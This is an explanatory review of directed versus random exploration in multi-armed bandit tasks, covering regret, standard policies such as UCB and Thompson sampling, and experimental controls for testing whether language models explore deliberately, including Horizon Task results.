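# Directed Exploration in Large Language Models and How to Test for It

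## What directed exploration is

Directed exploration means choosing an option because one knows little about it, while the new information can still improve later choices. For example, a diner who expects to stay in the neighbourhood might try the new restaurant across the street instead of the one they have eaten at for years. A chemist with the budget for a dozen more runs might try an untested reaction instead of the one with the best yield so far. Psychologists and computer scientists study this behaviour as one answer to the explore–exploit dilemma, in which an agent can use what it already knows (exploit) or find out more (explore), but rarely does both well with a single choice.

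Large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now face this dilemma too. Companies and researchers use them as agents that choose a long series of actions on their own, reading the results of earlier actions before choosing the next. A model that never tries unfamiliar options will settle for the first thing that works tolerably, while one that tries them haphazardly will waste much of its effort. An observer can find it hard to distinguish haphazard from deliberate exploration, since both lead to choices that look worse than the best one available.

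### The bandit task

Most research on the dilemma uses the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes an agent with K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the agent picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. The agent does not know these distributions. The problem is difficult because the agent sees only the reward of the arm it picked, so if it always picks arm 1, it never finds out whether arm 2 is better. The original application was medical trials, where doctors want to learn which drug works while giving the worse drug to as few patients as possible. A news site has the same problem when choosing which headline to show the next visitor.

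Many experiments use Bernoulli arms, which pay 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise 0. Others use arms whose payouts follow a bell curve around an average. Both versions leave out much of real decision making, because picking an arm changes what the agent knows but nothing else about its situation. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) gives this as the reason for using bandits, since it isolates the tradeoff between exploring and exploiting.

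The usual score is regret, the reward that an agent loses by not choosing the best arm every time. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on improving exploration by language models, writes it as

R(T) = T·μ* − E[ μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T) ]

where μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, μ(a_t) is the average payoff of the arm picked in round t, and E denotes the expected value. Only an agent that knew the best arm from the start could count on zero regret.

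An agent may pass over the arm that looks best because of either directed or random exploration. In directed exploration, the agent places extra value on arms it knows less about, so it picks the less familiar arm when all else is equal. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, call this extra value the information bonus. In random exploration, noise in the choice sometimes leads the agent to pick an arm that looks worse, and the noise doesn't favour unfamiliar arms over familiar ones.

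People use both directed and random exploration. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pooled data from 1,392 participants in the Horizon Task, a two-armed bandit that varies how many choices remain. Participants showed a larger information bonus and noisier choices when six choices remained than when one did. The two kinds of exploration also seem to depend on different brain systems. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) found that magnetic stimulation weakened directed exploration but left random exploration intact.

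### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent may be unable to predict an arm's next reward because it has not observed the arm enough. This is reducible uncertainty (also called epistemic uncertainty), and more observations remove it. The arm's rewards may also vary from one round to the next, which is irreducible noise. For example, the next toss of a fair coin is unpredictable even after a thousand tosses, though there is almost nothing left to learn about the coin. The contents of a sealed envelope that holds either a banknote or a blank slip are just as hard to predict, but opening it once removes the uncertainty. Directed exploration targets reducible uncertainty, as in the envelope. An agent that is drawn to the coin because its outcomes vary learns nothing useful from tossing it again.

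Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, keep the two apart in their equations. They write S² for the variance of the agent's belief about an arm's average, and σ² for the variance of single rewards around that average. In a task where averages stay fixed, each new reward from an arm shrinks S² by the rule

new S² = (1 − κ)·S², with κ = S² / (S² + σ²).

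In their two-armed task, S² starts at 100 and σ² is 10. After one reward, κ is about 0.91 and S² drops to 9.1. A second reward brings S² to 4.8, and ten rewards bring it just below 1, while σ² stays at 10. So after ten rewards the agent knows the arm's average to within about a point, but its prediction of the next reward will still be off by about three points, and ten more rewards will hardly change that. Simpler treatments don't compute S². They approximate uncertainty using the number of times the agent has sampled an option, as the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* notes.

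### A worked example

*Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* uses a textbook version of the dilemma with two levers. The learner knows that one lever pays half the time, but the other is new and its payoff is unknown. With specific numbers, we can calculate exactly when the new lever is worth trying.

Option A gives a reward of 0.6 every time, and the agent knows this. Option B gives a reward of either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. All the uncertainty about B is reducible, since one try removes it. Suppose the agent has h choices left (h is the horizon).

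Always taking A earns 0.6h. If the agent tries B first, that choice earns 0.5 on average. Half the time B turns out to be the good kind, and the remaining h − 1 choices earn 1 each. The other half of the time the agent goes back to A and earns 0.6 each. The average over the two cases is 0.8 per remaining choice, so the whole plan earns

0.5 + 0.8(h − 1) = 0.8h − 0.3.

Trying B is worse with one choice left (0.5 against 0.6), but it is already better at h = 2 (1.3 against 1.2), and with six choices left it leads by 4.5 to 3.6. Trying B loses 0.1 on the current choice, but the knowledge gained adds 0.2 to each later choice, or 1.0 in total when five follow. An ideal information bonus here would therefore be 0.2(h − 1), which falls to zero on the last choice.

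Trying B helps only if the agent uses what it learns in later choices. An agent that picks B and keeps picking it whatever the result earns 0.5h, or 3.0 over six choices. An agent that picks A five times and tries B on the sixth earns 3.5, less than if it had never tried B.

Regret is the difference between what an agent earns and what it would have earned had it known B's type in advance, which is 0.8 per choice on average. Trying B first has an expected regret of 0.3 however long the game lasts, while always taking A has an expected regret of 0.2h, which grows without limit as h increases.

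Now suppose that a fresh fair coin toss decides whether B gives 1 or 0 each time it is chosen, and that the agent knows this. B's average reward is still 0.5, and its first reward is as hard to predict as before. But the agent can't learn anything useful by choosing B, so each choice of B loses an average of 0.1 relative to the other option. Experimental controls can also be built from small changes like this, which alter what the agent can learn without changing the immediate odds.

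### Five standard policies

A policy is a rule for making the next choice based on the record so far. Below, Q(k) is the agent's estimate of arm k's average payoff, S(k) is the standard deviation of that estimate, and n(k) is the number of times the agent has picked arm k.

The greedy policy always picks the arm with the highest Q(k) and never explores. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a deliberately weak baseline. Suppose the policy tries each of two Bernoulli arms once, and the better arm pays 0 while the worse one pays 1. The worse arm's average will always stay above 0, which is the better arm's average, so the policy never returns to the better arm.

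Epsilon-greedy, the simplest form of random exploration, makes the greedy choice with probability 1 − ε and picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε. In an exploratory round, an arm that has been tried five hundred times is as likely to be picked as one that has never been tried. This wastes tries, which increases regret in the long run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that regret grows as T^(2/3) under the best setting of ε, while UCB and Thompson sampling, described below, keep it close to the square root of T.

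Softmax grades the noise by value. It picks arm k with probability

P(k) = exp(β·Q(k)) / Σⱼ exp(β·Q(j)),

where β is a number that sets how closely choices follow the estimates. At β = 0 every arm is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches greedy choice. An arm that looks slightly worse than the best gets more tries than one that looks hopeless, which is sensible. But S(k) appears nowhere in the formula, so this is still random exploration. As *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* points out about both softmax and epsilon-greedy, the exploratory actions do not necessarily go toward the most informative outcomes.

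The upper confidence bound policy (UCB) adds a bonus for ignorance and then picks the highest total:

choose the arm with the largest Q(k) + √(C / n(k)).

With C = 1, the value that Krishnamurthy and colleagues use, the bonus is 1 after a single try, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. A Bayesian version replaces the square root with a multiple of S(k). There is no noise in the rule, and all its exploration is directed. It is a rough tool all the same, because a fixed bonus does not shrink as the rounds run out. UCB pursues what the agent does not know, and takes no account of whether enough choices remain to make use of the answer. (In the theoretical version C grows with the logarithm of T, which allows for the length of the whole game but not for the number of rounds left.)

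Thompson sampling dates from 1933, and *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) credits it as the first bandit algorithm. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average payoff. In every round it draws one random value per arm from these distributions,

Q̃(k) ~ p(Q(k)), and then chooses the arm with the largest Q̃(k).

Thompson sampling is a mixed case because the choice is random, yet the agent's ignorance sets the amount of randomness. For two arms with bell-curve beliefs, the probability of picking arm 1 works out to

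P(1) = Φ( (Q(1) − Q(2)) / √(S(1)² + S(2)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an arm that trails by one point. If S is 0.5 for both arms, it gets about 8% of the choices; if S is 2 for both, it gets about 36%. So Thompson sampling explores more when the agent knows less, and settles down as it learns, which softmax with a fixed β does only insofar as the estimates move apart. On the other hand, when two arms have equal estimates the formula gives exactly one half, even if the agent knows one arm perfectly and the other barely at all. UCB would take the less familiar arm every time. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, put the distinction in terms of which uncertainty matters. Directed exploration follows relative uncertainty, the difference S(1) − S(2). The randomness of Thompson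 sampling follows total uncertainty, the square root in the formula above.

The figures below compare the five rules on options A and B. The starting estimate for B is 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and β = 10. The UCB bonus is one standard deviation, which for B is 0.5 before the first try.

| Policy | Chance that the first choice is B | Average earnings, h = 1 | Average earnings, h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0.60 | 3.60 |
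| Epsilon-greedy | 5% | 0.60 | 3.70 |
| Softmax | 27% | 0.57 | 4.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 0.55 | 4.31 |
| UCB | 100% | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Best possible plan | 0% at h = 1, 100% at h = 6 | 0.60 | 4.50 |

With these settings, the best plan changes its first choice when the horizon goes from one to six, but none of the five rules do. Random exploration also has some value in the longer game, since even trying B by accident reveals which kind it is.

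### A language model in the task

An experimenter has to describe the bandit to a language model in words. In the basic prompt of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the instructions tell the model that it is in a room with five coloured buttons. Each button gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability, and the model has to collect as much reward as it can in a stated number of steps. A second message contains the results so far (the blue button gave 1, the green button gave 0) and the question of which button to press next. A program reads the colour in the model's reply, draws the reward, adds the result to the list and sends the whole text back for the next round.

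The network's weights do not change during the game, so the model learns about the buttons only from this in-context history, the record of earlier choices and outcomes in its prompt. The wording of the record therefore matters somewhat, and experimenters vary it. Zhang and colleagues supply a structured data file that gives the round, the choice and the reward for each earlier step. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use either a raw list or a summary with the number of presses and the average reward of each button, so the model doesn't have to calculate them. They also vary the cover story, the form of the answer, whether the prompt mentions the need to explore, and whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. Together, these variations make 32 prompt designs for the same bandit.

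A model's behavior is harder to interpret when the prompt hints that it should explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* distinguishes prompts that state only the goal, leaving the model to infer that it needs to explore, from prompts that explicitly ask for exploration. Text output also causes practical problems that ordinary bandit algorithms do not have. As *DORA Explorer* notes, a language model can return a malformed or invalid answer, and its replies vary from one sample to the next.

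### Sampling temperature

Much of that variation comes from a setting called temperature. A language model does not output a word directly. It computes a score z for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software then draws one token with probability

P(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/τ),

where τ is the temperature. At low temperatures the top-scoring token nearly always wins, and at a setting of zero the software simply takes it. Higher temperatures flatten the odds. The formula is the softmax policy again, with 1/τ in place of β and the network's scores in place of payoff estimates.

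Raising the temperature (τ) makes a model try more things, but it doesn't favour the options the model has tried least. Suppose a model has pressed a blue button forty times and a green one never. At τ = 1, it gives a red button a probability of 0.90, and blue and green 0.05 each. At τ = 2, red falls to 0.68, and blue and green both rise to 0.16, even though only green is untried. Raising the temperature never changes the order of the options, and options with equal scores stay equally likely at every temperature. Any preference for green because it is untried must therefore already be in the scores, and a high temperature weakens it. When the model reasons in writing first, the temperature also affects every word of the reasoning, so it can change the choice indirectly, though still by chance.

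For this reason, Krishnamurthy and colleagues run most of their tests at temperature zero, which makes the model deterministic and isolates any deliberate exploration. They describe a temperature of 1 as adding an outside source of randomness that may or may not spread the choices over the arms. Zhang and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all from 2024 and early 2025, at low, default and high temperatures. The fitted measures of random and directed exploration changed slightly, within overlapping margins of error, and showed no systematic shift in strategy.

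## What would count as evidence, and what can imitate it

Suppose a language model has chosen option A four times, received 0.6 each time, and now picks B, which it has never tried. This could be directed exploration, but the model might also have picked B at random, or because it is working through a list, alternates between options, favours the letter B, or prefers payoffs that vary. Even a thousand choices of this kind would fit most of these explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that would affect the model's choice under one explanation but not under the others.

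A directed explorer picks B because it knows too little about B and can later use what it learns. If either condition is removed, it should stop picking B, even though B's immediate odds haven't changed.

### Three versions of option B

The earlier example had two versions. In the first, B has a fixed type (always 1 or always 0), so it is worth trying with six choices left but not with one. In the second, the coin version, there is nothing to learn however many choices are left. In a third version, B has a fixed type again but disappears after one try, so the agent learns B's type but can't use that information. Over six choices, trying B once earns an average of 3.5, and leaving it alone earns 3.6.

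The table gives the chance that each rule picks B right after four choices of A. The settings are the same as in the earlier comparison (ε = 0.1, β = 10, and a UCB bonus of one standard deviation).

| Rule | B has a fixed type, h = 6 | B has a fixed type, h = 1 | B is a fresh coin toss, h = 6 | B disappears after one try, h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UCB | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
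| Thompson sampling | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Softmax | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Try each option once, take the least used, alternate, prefer the label B, or prefer variable payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the best plan picks B in the first column and in no other. UCB and Thompson sampling don't pick the coin because the agent already knows the coin's average payoff, so S(B) is zero. (A version of UCB that only counts tries would pick the coin too, since B hasn't been tried yet.) But both rules still pick the B that disappears.

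A model that misreads the rules will fail these tests whether or not it can do directed exploration. The experimenter can check for misreading by asking the model, before it chooses, what B would pay on a second try if the first paid 1.

### Rival explanations and how to separate them

A model that simply chooses more randomly in longer games can appear to be seeking out the unknown option, B. In the original example, B trails A by 0.1, and softmax with β = 10 picks B 27% of the time. Lowering β to 2 makes choices more random and raises that figure to 45%. Adding games in which B is ahead helps distinguish this noise from an information bonus. If A's reward is 0.4, so that B leads by 0.1, the same increase in noise cuts B's share from 73% to 55%, while an information bonus raises it in both kinds of game.

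Free play makes it even harder to tell information seeking from mistakes. Zajkowski and colleagues point out that participants learn only about the options they choose, and they mostly choose the rewarding ones. The unfamiliar option therefore usually looks worse, and picking it could be either information seeking or a mistake. The Horizon Task removes this correlation between familiarity and reward by starting each game with four forced choices. In some games participants see one result from one option and three from the other, and in others they see two from each. Choosing the less familiar option in the unequal games measures information seeking, and choosing the option with the lower average in the equal games measures noise. This works only for the first free choice, because the correlation returns quickly once participants choose for themselves.

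Apparent noise may also be a rule that the analyst has missed. Luo and colleagues raise this possibility for human choices and test it with deep neural networks, which can pick up patterns that the usual models of choice leave out. If choices in long games remain harder to predict even with a flexible network, a missed pattern cannot explain all of the extra variability. With a language model, the experimenter can check more directly by sending exactly the same game many times and seeing how much the answers differ.

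Different counting habits need different controls. To control for a habit of trying each option once, the experimenter can give the agent a record that already contains a result from every option. An agent that picks the least used option would still appear to explore, so the experimenter also has to separate the number of tries from what remains to be learned. Suppose the agent's initial uncertainty about each option's average payoff has a variance of 100. One option always pays the same amount, so a single try settles its value. Another has payoffs with a variance of 400, so after five tries the agent's estimate of its average still has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. An agent that picks the least used option would choose the first, while directed exploration would lead to the second.

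An alternating agent's choice depends on the order of past results, which carries no information when payoffs are fixed. Reordering the same results so that the last choice was B should make an alternating agent switch to A but should not change a directed explorer's choice. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a related manipulation to test for the opposite habit, picking the most frequent option. They filled the in-context history with random choices and then repeated the last one up to a hundred times. The smallest model in Google's Gemma2 family, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent option 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

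Preferences for labels can be strong enough to override the rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a three-armed bandit with named arms, then swapped the names of the best and worst arms. When the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" matched the arms' rewards, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.00, on a scale where 1 means taking the worst arm every time. After the swap, its regret was 0.79. With random strings such as "f4tjo5" as names, its regret was 0.16, close to UCB's 0.15. This match is weak evidence of directed exploration because the rewards had no noise. One try of each arm revealed its reward, so a model following the rule "try each option once" would have looked just like UCB.

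An option's label or position may also affect a model's choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) told models to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y, each of which had a 25% chance of yielding it. On the first trial the models almost always chose X. At temperature zero, DeepSeek's model then chose the same planet in at least 80 of the 100 trials in 97% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 90%. Because the instructions always named X first, the design does not show whether the letter or its position led the models to choose X. Varying the two independently would separate their effects.

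A model may also choose untested options because it overestimates their rewards. Zajkowski and colleagues found that a high starting estimate for these options affects choices in much the same way as an information bonus, because the estimate has more influence where there is less evidence. This may have happened in Austin and colleagues' study, where language models explored far more when all rewards were negative than when all were positive. The paper attributes the difference to a scale of rewards that the models learned to expect in training. An agent that assumes an untried arm gives about zero will leave an arm that gives −25 and stay with one that gives 75, even if it places no value on information. This explanation would be weaker if the prompt stated the range of rewards, or if adding a constant to every reward left the choices unchanged.

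An agent that likes risk will favor B because B's payoffs vary. The coin version was built to detect this, since such an agent takes the coin as readily as the original B. The coin version does not detect a preference for unfamiliar options in themselves. *Learning the value of information and reward over time* calls this uncertainty preference, which means choosing the least observed option whether or not the information has any later use. That study had no games of different known lengths, and it acknowledges that its measure of directed exploration might include some of this preference. The standard remedy is a game with one choice left. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that this game provides a baseline for each person's attraction or aversion to ambiguity, and that only the change from that baseline counts as exploration.

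The last alternative explanation is that the model is reciting UCB, which appears often in textbooks and code repositories. Some prompts strongly cue it. Schmied and colleagues' prompt, for example, begins "You are a bandit algorithm in a room with 5 buttons". Removing the word "bandit" helps a little, but a better test is a task in which UCB gives the wrong answer. Russo and Van Roy (2014) describe one in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*. One of K buttons pays 1 and the rest pay 0. An extra button never pays the most, but the size of its payment reveals which of the K buttons pays 1. UCB and Thompson sampling never press the extra button because they only try options that might be best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) uses the same example to show where testing the most promising options is a poor way to learn.

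The example needs a small change before it can serve as a test. In the original, the extra button pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good button. With ten buttons that averages 0.146, while an ordinary button averages 0.1, so even a greedy agent would press the extra one. Dividing the payment by ten lowers its average to 0.015. With one choice left, an ordinary button is then better. With six choices left, pressing the extra button first reveals the good one and earns about 5.0 in total, while trying the ordinary buttons one at a time earns 2.1 on average. A model that presses the extra button with six choices left and avoids it with one cannot be following UCB.

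### What a horizon effect shows

The strongest single piece of behavioural evidence available comes from comparing a model's choices in two games with identical records and payoffs, where the prompts differ only in how many choices remain. Habits, label preferences, optimism and risk taking would not make a model choose differently in the two games. If it picks the unfamiliar option more often in the longer game, and noise cannot account for the increase, its choice probably depends on being able to use the information later.

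The absence of a horizon effect is weaker evidence than its presence. UCB with a fixed bonus picks B whether six choices remain or one, so it shows no horizon effect, yet it explores only in response to ignorance. The coin version can still identify such an agent, because the agent stops picking B as soon as there is nothing to learn. This shows that the agent responds to its ignorance but not to how useful the information would be. Such an agent explores sensibly when many choices remain but wastes choices near the end.

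Russo and Van Roy give an extreme example of this waste. A shop can show a customer as many products as it likes, so the best policy is always to show everything. An algorithm designed to gain information for its own sake shows the full range once and learns the customer's favourite. It then withdraws that product, giving up half the reward, to learn the second favourite, which the shop will never need to know.

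### Why high reward proves little

Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which Planet X gave a reward three quarters of the time and Planet Y one quarter. In their better settings, the models earned between 72.7 and 74.2 rewards per hundred trials, but a player who always chose X would average 75. The models tended to start with X, which happened to be the better planet, so their scores looked like those of excellent learners. When both planets were equally likely to give a reward, the scores were about 25 whatever the models did, so the total did not show that they almost never switched.

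Chance has a similar effect in single games. With six choices left, an agent that tries B and finds the bad type earns 3.0, while an agent that never tries B earns 3.6. This happens in half of all games, even though trying B is the better policy.

Even agents that always succeed can differ in how they explore. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models search a grid map for the parts of a task, with all meaningful names replaced by symbols. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every task. In the second half of the search, Gemini kept entering cells it had not seen, while Claude headed for known targets and passed over unseen cells even when visiting them would have added no steps. Park and colleagues therefore count errors as well as successes. Their measure flags moves that no reasonable strategy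 would make, such as circling through explored territory while unexplored cells remain. Across 13 models, the rate of exploration errors predicted success closely (R² = 0.947), but success rates did not distinguish the two styles. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) takes a similar precaution by comparing the action patterns of models trained on bandits with those of UCB and greedy policies.

### What would count against directed exploration

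Not exploring is the correct behavior when exploring is pointless, so a negative result needs a task in which simple exploring strategies outperform a model that doesn't explore. *Failing to Explore* (2026) meets this condition because basic explore-then-exploit programs beat the language models on every task, whatever the number of tries allowed. In one task, a search for the highest point of a hidden landscape, the models often settled on a local peak early and spent most of their remaining tries near it.

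The measuring instrument needs the same kind of check. Zhang and colleagues fitted one statistical model of choice both to language models and to known algorithms. In the two-armed task the fit gave UCB an information bonus of 1.40, as it should. In the four-armed task it gave UCB −9.98, although UCB adds a bonus for unfamiliar arms by construction. A negative bonus for a language model in the four-armed task is then no evidence that the model avoids the unknown. (Checks of this kind belong to what statisticians call parameter recovery.)

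Small samples also produce false negatives. Suppose a model picks the unfamiliar option in 45% of short games and 55% of long ones. With twenty games of each length, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points, so the test will usually miss the effect. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly 390 games of each length. At temperature zero these have to be different games, because repeating the same one adds no information.

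The choice of histories matters too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues drew 50 bandit histories from each of several sources, such as games played by UCB, and asked the models for the next choice in each history separately. They found it hard to tell from these choices whether the models were too greedy or too close to uniform, even though the models clearly differed from the standard algorithms over whole games. Results from a single prompt also provide little evidence. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023) reran an earlier Horizon Task experiment and changed only the wording and sampling settings, which is how to find out whether a failure comes from the model or the prompt.

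Finally, a model can seek information and still rarely switch choices. Perseveration, the tendency to repeat the last choice, reduces switching and may hide an information bonus. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* found both perseveration and directed exploration in people, and the evidence for directed exploration remained after the analysis accounted for perseveration. A low switching rate is evidence against directed exploration only if the analysis makes a similar adjustment.

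It also helps to know which step a failing model gets wrong. When Schmied and colleagues had their software try every arm once before the model began choosing, Gemma2 27B performed almost as well as UCB. The model could evidently use the results once it had them, so its problem was collecting them.

### Default behaviour and capability

Asking whether language models explore can mean asking what they do by default or what they can do when told to explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* found that models whose prompt stated only the goal often committed early to a poor arm, apparently because they did not infer that they needed to explore. Park and colleagues tried four versions of a single sentence about strategy in their prompt. GPT-4.1 made the fewest exploration errors and had the highest success rate when that sentence told it to prioritise exploration.

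When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a structured summary of what it had already found, its success rate rose from 63% to 93% and its exploration error rate fell from 0.30 to 0.05. So part of what looks like a weak tendency to explore may be difficulty keeping track of a long history.

Results with the default prompt matter most to someone deploying a model with an ordinary prompt, while results with the best prompt are more relevant to whether these networks can explore in a directed way at all. The rival explanations apply to both. A model can follow the instruction "make sure to explore" by trying things at random, and if the instruction also makes it pick the coin, the model is only complying with the instruction. A good result would be a model that follows the instruction where information is useful and ignores the coin and the disappearing option.

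### The argument of "Sampling Is Not Curiosity"

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that none of this amounts to curiosity yet, and that current agents explore "stochastically" rather than "curiously". They reason that a language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so the network remains the same function from the text in its context to the probabilities of the next token. Raising the temperature, drawing many answers, searching a tree of possibilities or retrieving documents changes how the software samples from that function or what text goes in, but the function itself learns nothing about the environment.

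The paper takes its standard from research on artificial curiosity in reinforcement learning. Early systems rewarded an agent for surprising observations, so it could get stuck watching television static, which stays surprising even though there is nothing to learn from it. The coin version of B poses the same problem. Later systems rewarded improvement in the agent's predictions. The paper derives four requirements from this history. The agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and those predictions must improve during the task because of what it observes. It must choose actions where it expects its predictions to improve, and it must keep the improvement after the observations have left its context. A fifth requirement, that the agent choose its own questions, applies only to open-ended work.

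One example is an agent that studies a new material. A stochastic explorer generates varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious explorer predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, then runs the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses.

The obvious objection is that a language model does learn from its context, since its predictions about a button improve as results accumulate, with no change to the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this for the first two requirements. They reply that learning from context does not by itself make the model choose actions for what it will learn from them, and that the improvement is lost when the context is gone. They also cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that agents come across useful information and then fail to act on it.

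Fixed weights don't rule out directed exploration. UCB is also a fixed function, and it explores in a directed way without any randomness in its choices. During a game, only the counts and averages that go into its formula change. A behavioural definition of directed exploration is based on which features of the situation the choice depends on, so it doesn't require inner curiosity or a change of weights. Lasting memory is also unnecessary in a bandit game that fits into one prompt.

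Directed exploration shares the paper's third requirement for curiosity, that an agent choose actions for what they will teach. The paper treats curiosity as a computational category, not a behavioural one. Yet for systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect, it says only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", and it proposes behavioural tests. The test for the third requirement is whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions with similar task value, and whether that preference disappears when the experimenter removes the signal behind it. An ordinary choice experiment can test for the preference, but removing the signal requires access to it, which for a bare language model means measurements inside the network. If a model at temperature zero reproduced the top row of the table, with labels, order and horizon all controlled, that would be strong evidence against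 the claim that its exploration is only stochastic.

### Does following a rule count?

Suppose a model writes out the UCB formula, calculates the bonus for each arm and picks the arm with the highest sum of estimated reward and bonus. On one view, this is fully directed exploration, because the bonus, and therefore the choice, depends on how little the model knows about each arm. Similarly, a chemist who uses a textbook formula to select the next experiment still runs that experiment to learn from the result, even without having derived the formula.

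The other answer is that the people who devised UCB had a reason for the bonus, but the model doesn't. They knew that information is useful over a long game. A model that merely applies their rule will also apply it on the last choice, and to an option that is about to disappear. On this view, the model picks B because B is uncertain, and not because the information can improve later choices, which is the second half of the definition.

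A model that writes out a rule has given only weak evidence that it follows the rule. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to calculate the UCB values and then act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. When the calculation was correct, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best arm it had already tried. An experimenter therefore has to score the choices separately from the written reasoning.

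The two answers differ only over cases in which the rule doesn't match the value of the information, and an experimenter can construct those cases. This is harder for better rules. The knowledge gradient, which Russo and Van Roy also discuss, multiplies the expected gain from one try by the number of rounds left. For B this gives 0.2(h − 1), the ideal bonus, so a model that applied this rule from memory would reproduce the whole top row of the table. It would still fail if, for example, a known arm paid half the time and an unknown one paid either three quarters or one quarter of the time, with the better type no more than 25% likely. A single success can't raise the estimate for the unknown arm above one half, so the rule assigns no value to trying it, and the model would never try it, however long the game.

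A model that also passed this test might still be reciting a more sophisticated rule. But to give the right answer in every such variation, the rule would have to track both what the agent doesn't know and what it could do with that information, and it is hard to say what else "genuine" directed exploration would require.

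## Horizon Task experiments with language models

*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Horizon Task, which compares people's choices in long and short games to find out whether they explore deliberately, by chance, or both. Since 2023, researchers have turned the task into text and run it on GPT-3 and several dozen other language models. Most of the well-known models earned more reward than people did, yet they hardly explored. This is possible because exploring adds little reward in this task.

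### How the task works

The player sees two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. One machine has an average of 40 or 60 points, and the other's average is 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points away from it. Individual payouts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8. Each game has new averages, which stay fixed until the game ends.

For the first four choices, the computer tells the player which machine to pick. In an equal game, written [2 2], the player sees two results from each machine. In an unequal game, written [1 3], the player sees one result from one machine and three from the other. The player then chooses freely, either once (horizon 1) or six times (horizon 6), and knows from the start how many free choices there will be. The main analysis uses only the first free choice.

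The forced choices remove the link that free play creates between how often the player has seen a machine and how well it has paid. Before either machine has paid anything, the experimenter decides which one the player will see only once, so the less-seen machine looks better about as often as it looks worse.

Zajkowski and colleagues measure directed exploration as the increase in choices of the less-seen machine from short to long games. They measure random exploration as the increase in choices of the lower-average machine from short to long [2 2] games.

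The usual statistical model estimates both from the same choices. In the form that Luo and colleagues use, the probability of picking machine A over machine B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + α·ΔI + B₀)/η)).

Here ΔR is A's average so far minus B's. ΔI is +1 if A is the less-seen machine, −1 if B is, and 0 in equal games. B₀ is a preference for the left or right side of the screen. The information bonus α is in points, so α = 8 means the player is indifferent when the less-seen machine's average is 8 points lower. The noise η sets how gradually choices shift from one machine to the other as ΔR changes.

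### What people do

In the first experiment, 31 students played 320 games each. With six choices left, they picked the less-seen machine about half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. In long games, 25 of the 30 students in the analysis had a larger information bonus and 28 made noisier choices.

A rough calculation shows how large a bonus makes sense for a player who begins with no expectations about the averages, makes one more choice, and then keeps to whichever machine looks better. One more result typically moves the estimate for the less-seen machine by 5.7 points, but the estimate for the other machine by only 2.3. If the two look equally good, starting with the less-seen machine gains about 6.7 points over the five choices that follow. This advantage shrinks as the less-seen machine falls behind and disappears when it trails by about 4 points, so 4 points is roughly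 the largest bonus this simple plan justifies. The students' bonus in long games was about twice that. With one choice left, the right bonus is zero. The original experiment's comparison with the optimal strategy also found that people overvalued the information.

Noise is harder to justify, since an optimal player would have none, but it can substitute for more difficult calculation. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that the optimal choice is usually too hard to compute, and that well-tuned random exploration can come close to optimal performance. The two measures also seem to reflect different traits. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports that how much people discount delayed rewards is related only to directed exploration.

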